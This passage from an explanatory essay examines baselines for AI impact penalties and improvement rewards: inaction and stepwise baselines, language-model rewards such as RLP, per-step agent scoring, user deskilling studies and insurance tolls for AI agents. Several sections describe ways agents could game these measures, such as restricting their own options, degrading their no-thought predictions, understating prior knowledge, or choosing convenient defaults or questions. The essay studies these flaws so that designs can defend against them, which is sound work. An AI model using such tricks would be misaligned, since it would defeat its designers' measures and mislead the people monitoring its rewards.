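This works in all three examples. The robot gets its reward when it takes the vase off the belt, so the new baseline contains an intact vase and there is nothing to offset. The car gets no reward before it reaches B, so until then the baseline has the car parked and the pedestrian safe, and so the car brakes. Until the shopping robot reaches the shop, its baseline is a house with the door shut.

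However, a restart wipes out the record of any harm the agent has already done. Krakovna would add rollouts at each restart to catch effects that haven't happened yet. The method also needs rewards to be rare. If the car earned a point for every metre, the baseline would restart every metre and behave much like the stepwise one. The agent also has some control over when it earns a reward, and therefore over when its baseline restarts.

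Another option is to penalize the agent only for the change in distance at each step. Naiff and Goel describe such a penalty, γd(next state) − d(current state), where each d is the distance from the baseline at that time. The terms cancel as they did for progress rewards, leaving only γᵀd(final state) after T steps. With the inaction baseline, a robot that opens a door and closes it again cancels the penalty for opening it, apart from discounting. But a robot can also cancel the penalty for rescuing the vase by putting it back on the belt, so the conflict remains.

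The inaction baseline also has the practical drawback that the agent must keep track of time. The penalty at step 50, for example, compares the world with what it would have been after 50 idle steps, but standard learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant. Krakovna suggests picking a random number N, simulating N steps of the agent's policy and N steps of inaction from the start, and comparing the results once. This requires a model of the effects of every action, while the rollouts in the stepwise method need only a model of the effects of doing nothing.

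### An agent that ties its own hands

Stuart Armstrong responded to Krakovna's post with a different objection, that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time. Such an agent can gain by restricting its own later options. The objection is sound, but the stepwise baseline does not cause the inconsistency.

Suppose a robot has to press a blue button. Its impact penalty measures changes in attainable utility for one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button worth 10 points, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The direct route starts seven steps from the red button, passes within three steps of it, and ends seven steps away again. The most the robot could get from the red button is 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.8 points at the start, 7.3 at the nearest point and 4.8 at the end. The penalty counts both the rise and the fall, so the total penalty for the trip is about 5.0.

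The robot could instead lock its steering, without losing any reward, so that it can't turn towards the red button for 40 turns. The attainable value would drop to 0.1 at once, for a penalty of 4.7. Walking past the button would then add no penalty, because no step would change how soon the robot could press it. Giving up an option it was never going to use would lower the robot's total penalty by 0.3 points.

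The starting-state and inaction baselines have the same flaw. Both compare the robot with one that stays seven steps from the red button, so the robot loses 2.5 points a step at its nearest point. It would lose nothing if it could ensure that it never got within seven turns of the button.

The inconsistency comes from the distance measure, which depends on the best result the agent could achieve and therefore on the agent's abilities. If the distance were just the number of broken vases, the penalty would be an ordinary reward based on the state of the world, and the agent would gain nothing by limiting its own abilities. Even so, a formal proof of consistency is weak reassurance, because a designer can describe the locked steering as part of the state of the world, and the agent then counts as consistent even though its behavior hasn't changed.

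Naiff and Goel add a more general warning, that effects an agent produces through other systems can escape a stepwise penalty.

### Paying a language model for useful thoughts

Researchers have mostly used impact measures in small test environments, but developers already train language models on improvement scores. A model scored on improvement gains from a baseline that is low, rather than one that is close to the actual outcome.

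Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply such a score to ordinary text. Before predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), the model writes a short chain of thought. Its reward is

r = log p(next token | text and thought) − log p̄(next token | text).

If the right token has a probability of 0.2 without the thought and 0.4 with it, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The probability without the thought comes from a copy of the model that doesn't think. After each training step, the copy's parameters become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the current model's, so about half of any change to the model reaches the copy after 700 steps.

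Hatamizadeh and colleagues say they use this slow average because a frozen copy would fall too far behind the model to be a useful comparison, while a copy with no lag would push the difference towards zero and invite "degenerate strategies". They describe the lag as a protection against reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

They also treat the reward as a fixed number when they update the model, so no gradient passes through either term. If the current model instead supplied both probabilities and training adjusted it to widen the gap directly, the model could improve its score by getting worse at predicting without a thought. Lowering the probability without a thought from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the reward by log 2, the same amount as a better thought that raises the probability with a thought from 0.4 to 0.8. Blocking the gradient prevents this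 because the update then changes only how likely the model is to write each thought.

Some influence is left, because the same parameters produce thoughts and predictions, and the copy slowly follows them. But in the published algorithm this can't affect what the model learns. Like GRPO, the algorithm subtracts a group's average reward from each member's, and here the group is several thoughts written for the same position. Write Sᵢ for the log probability with thought i, S̄ for the group's average and B for the score without a thought. Then

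(Sᵢ − B) − (S̄ − B) = Sᵢ − S̄.

B is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels when their rewards are compared, and a frozen copy, a lagged copy and the current model would all produce the same update. The reasons for the lag would matter in a version that used the reward without the group comparison. Here the copy affects only the reported reward, which could mislead people monitoring it because it would rise if the copy's predictions got worse.

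The gains on separate tests are better evidence. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 36.0% across mathematics and science benchmarks after this training, compared with 30.3% before it and 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text. In another comparison, it scored 43.4%, while a version trained on 35 times as much data scored 38.0%. Checking the model's predictions without thoughts would show whether the baseline had also fallen.

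*InfoMem* (2026) trains an agent that reads a long document in pieces and keeps notes. It rewards the agent for notes that make the right answer more likely than it would be without them. The current model supplies both probabilities, so the baseline has no lag. Again, the baseline depends only on the question, so it cancels when the method compares successful attempts at the same question.

An agent that chooses the questions can move its baseline even if the model that supplies the baseline is frozen. In *Dr. Free* (2026), one model writes search questions, and a frozen model measures how much the intended evidence raises the probability of the answer, compared with the best available shortcut. If the evidence raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.7 for one question and from 0.1 to 0.5 for another, the writer scores higher on the second. That is intended, because a good search question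 should be hard to answer without searching. But the writer would also score higher by selecting questions that the frozen model happens to be bad at for some irrelevant reason.

### Scoring an agent after every step

A search agent may take many turns before it answers, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which turns helped. *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on earlier work that scores each turn by how much it changes the probability the model gives to the right answer. The baseline for each turn is therefore the probability after the previous turn.

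Suppose the probability goes from 10% to 30%, then 25%, then 70%. The gains are 20, −5 and 45 points, which add up to the 60-point rise from start to finish. If the rule ignored losses, the agent could score higher by repeatedly confusing itself and recovering, much as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

Even with correct arithmetic, an agent can collect rewards on a run that scores zero on the task. In *CIGPO* (2026), agents read evidence over several turns and earned a reward for each gain in information. Across 3,972 runs, the average total gain was 4.06 for correct answers, 2.10 for wrong answers in a valid format, and 2.97 for runs that broke the format rules and so scored zero. The malformed runs lasted longer than those with wrong answers, at 2.0 turns compared with 1.3, and had a slightly lower gain per turn. The paper suggests withholding these rewards from malformed runs.

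A more basic problem is that the "before" score may be wrong. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) recorded an agent answering 100 questions from the medical literature, in 11 steps each. They then had a model score the same steps by looking directly at the state of the work, with and without a summary written by another model. The two methods disagreed about whether a step had helped or hurt in 48.3% of comparisons, compared with 0.3% when Zhang and Li repeated the same method.

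The summaries seem to have raised the baseline. The agent had found no evidence before the search step, yet 97 of the 100 longer summaries in a follow-up included a claim of support for at least one of the possible answers. If the evaluator accepts such a claim, the "before" score is already high and real evidence seems to add little. The average gain on the 65 searches that found something was −1.9 in log odds, and it rose to +3.9 when Zhang and Li told the summarizer to use only explicit evidence.

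This is baseline error rather than manipulation, because nobody wrote the summaries to influence the scores. The result also comes from a single workflow, and Zhang and Li did not check the shorter summaries used in their main comparison for false claims. But it shows how sensitive step scores are to how the starting point is described. An agent that wrote its own "before" summary would be in the position of a teacher who gives the September test, and would gain by understating what it already knew.

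### What if users get worse without the assistant?

Suppose a company scores a study assistant on how much better users do with it than without it. After six months, the company compares two versions. People who never had either version score 60.

| Version | Users with the assistant | Same users alone | Difference | Lead over people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers | 78 | 50 | 28 | 18 |
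| Teaches | 82 | 70 | 12 | 22 |

The second version leaves users better off both with and without the assistant, but it scores 16 points lower on the company's measure because users of the first version can no longer manage alone.

A baseline taken from people who never used the assistant ranks the versions correctly, because neither version can affect it. But it doesn't penalize a loss of unaided skill. If the first version's users scored 83 with the assistant, that version would win on this measure too, even though they had lost just as much skill. A company that cares about what users can do alone has to score that separately.

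Training that rewards one conversation at a time creates little incentive for the first version, because the user's ability is already fixed when the conversation starts. The incentive appears if training rewards results over months, or if the company keeps whichever version of the agent shows the larger difference.

Some evidence suggests that unaided performance can fall. Bastani and colleagues gave secondary school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted access improved the pupils' practice scores, but they did worse than a control group when they later worked alone. A tutor version that guided pupils through the problems largely avoided the harm.

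Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomized trials with 1,222 adults. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then on three more without AI. The group that had used GPT-5 got 57% of these three right and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the control group.

Part of that gap came from selection. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, where weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second trial, everyone took a short test before the AI was available, and the researchers used that test for the exclusions. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer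 was. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers got 65%, and those who had asked for hints got 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same limitation. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but this may be because weaker solvers asked for help more often.

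The evidence from medicine is mixed. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, and differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

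Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
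| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but their patients in the last period were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times those before the AI, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 1.34. The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway. But the two studies counted different things, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last period.

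The randomized trials show that people can do worse alone shortly after using AI, but nobody has established a lasting loss of skill. The trials are evidence that the counterfactual can move, but none shows an AI system lowering users' skill on purpose or having anything to gain from doing so.

### Agreeing on the default in advance

Insurers of AI agents would face the question of what "doing nothing" means every time an agent acts. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging a toll for each action with outside consequences:

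toll = risk if the agent takes the action − risk if it takes the safe default.

If the result is negative, the charge is zero. The contract specifies the default for each kind of action before the insurer prices anything. The default must be the least committing action that serves the same intent. For example, the default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for someone to approve.

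The timing matters because a riskier default means a lower toll. Suppose the risk of paying an invoice automatically is $300 and the risk of the default, preparing it for approval, is $20, so the toll is $280. If the company running the agent could choose the default after seeing that figure, it might pick "schedule the payment for midnight", which has a risk of $290, and pay only $10 for the same action.

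This is clearly better than an undefined "do nothing", and it suits office work, where most actions have a natural draft version. It is less useful for a moving car. The baseline also still depends on the agent, because the contract fixes the default action but not the state in which the agent takes it. Chen calculates both risks given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own earlier actions.

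The open-door problem therefore recurs in a new form. An agent pays a toll for the risk when it sets up an automatic weekly order. After that, it owes no further toll for leaving the order in place, and it gains nothing by cancelling because there are no negative tolls. This may be acceptable to an insurer, which has already collected the price of the risk, but probably not to the customer whose warehouse is filling up.

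Chen does prevent another way of lowering the bill, splitting a large action into small ones. Each action's toll can be the increase it causes in Φ, a function of the total exposure so far. If Φ is the square of the exposure, one action of 10 units costs 100, and two actions of 5 units cost 25 and 75, also 100 in total. This works only while the insurer counts both actions towards the same total exposure, and Chen leaves the definition of that total to the contract.

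The contract can also set a budget for tolls and let the agent act only if a cautious upper estimate of the action's toll fits within what is left. Total tolls then stay within the budget as long as the estimates hold. Chen does not claim that this makes agents safer overall. An agent with no safer way to do its job might refuse to do it, or the tolls might push it towards a worse outcome elsewhere. The estimates are also harder to trust once the agent chooses actions in response to them.

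A companion paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), deals with an agent that fails to act. If a model produces a malformed command, nothing happens, and a simple contract would record the safe default and charge nothing. In one set of runs, Kimi-K2.5 failed this way about 36% of the time. Suppose an average successful action has a toll of $12 and is worth $8 to the company, while a failure costs the company $3. The company then loses $4 on each success and only $3 on each failure, so it would do better with a less reliable model. Chen's remedy is to send failures to a person and charge a fee for each one. Any fee above $1 would be enough here, and a fee equal to the average toll would always be enough, so the insurer wouldn't need to know what the action was worth to the company.
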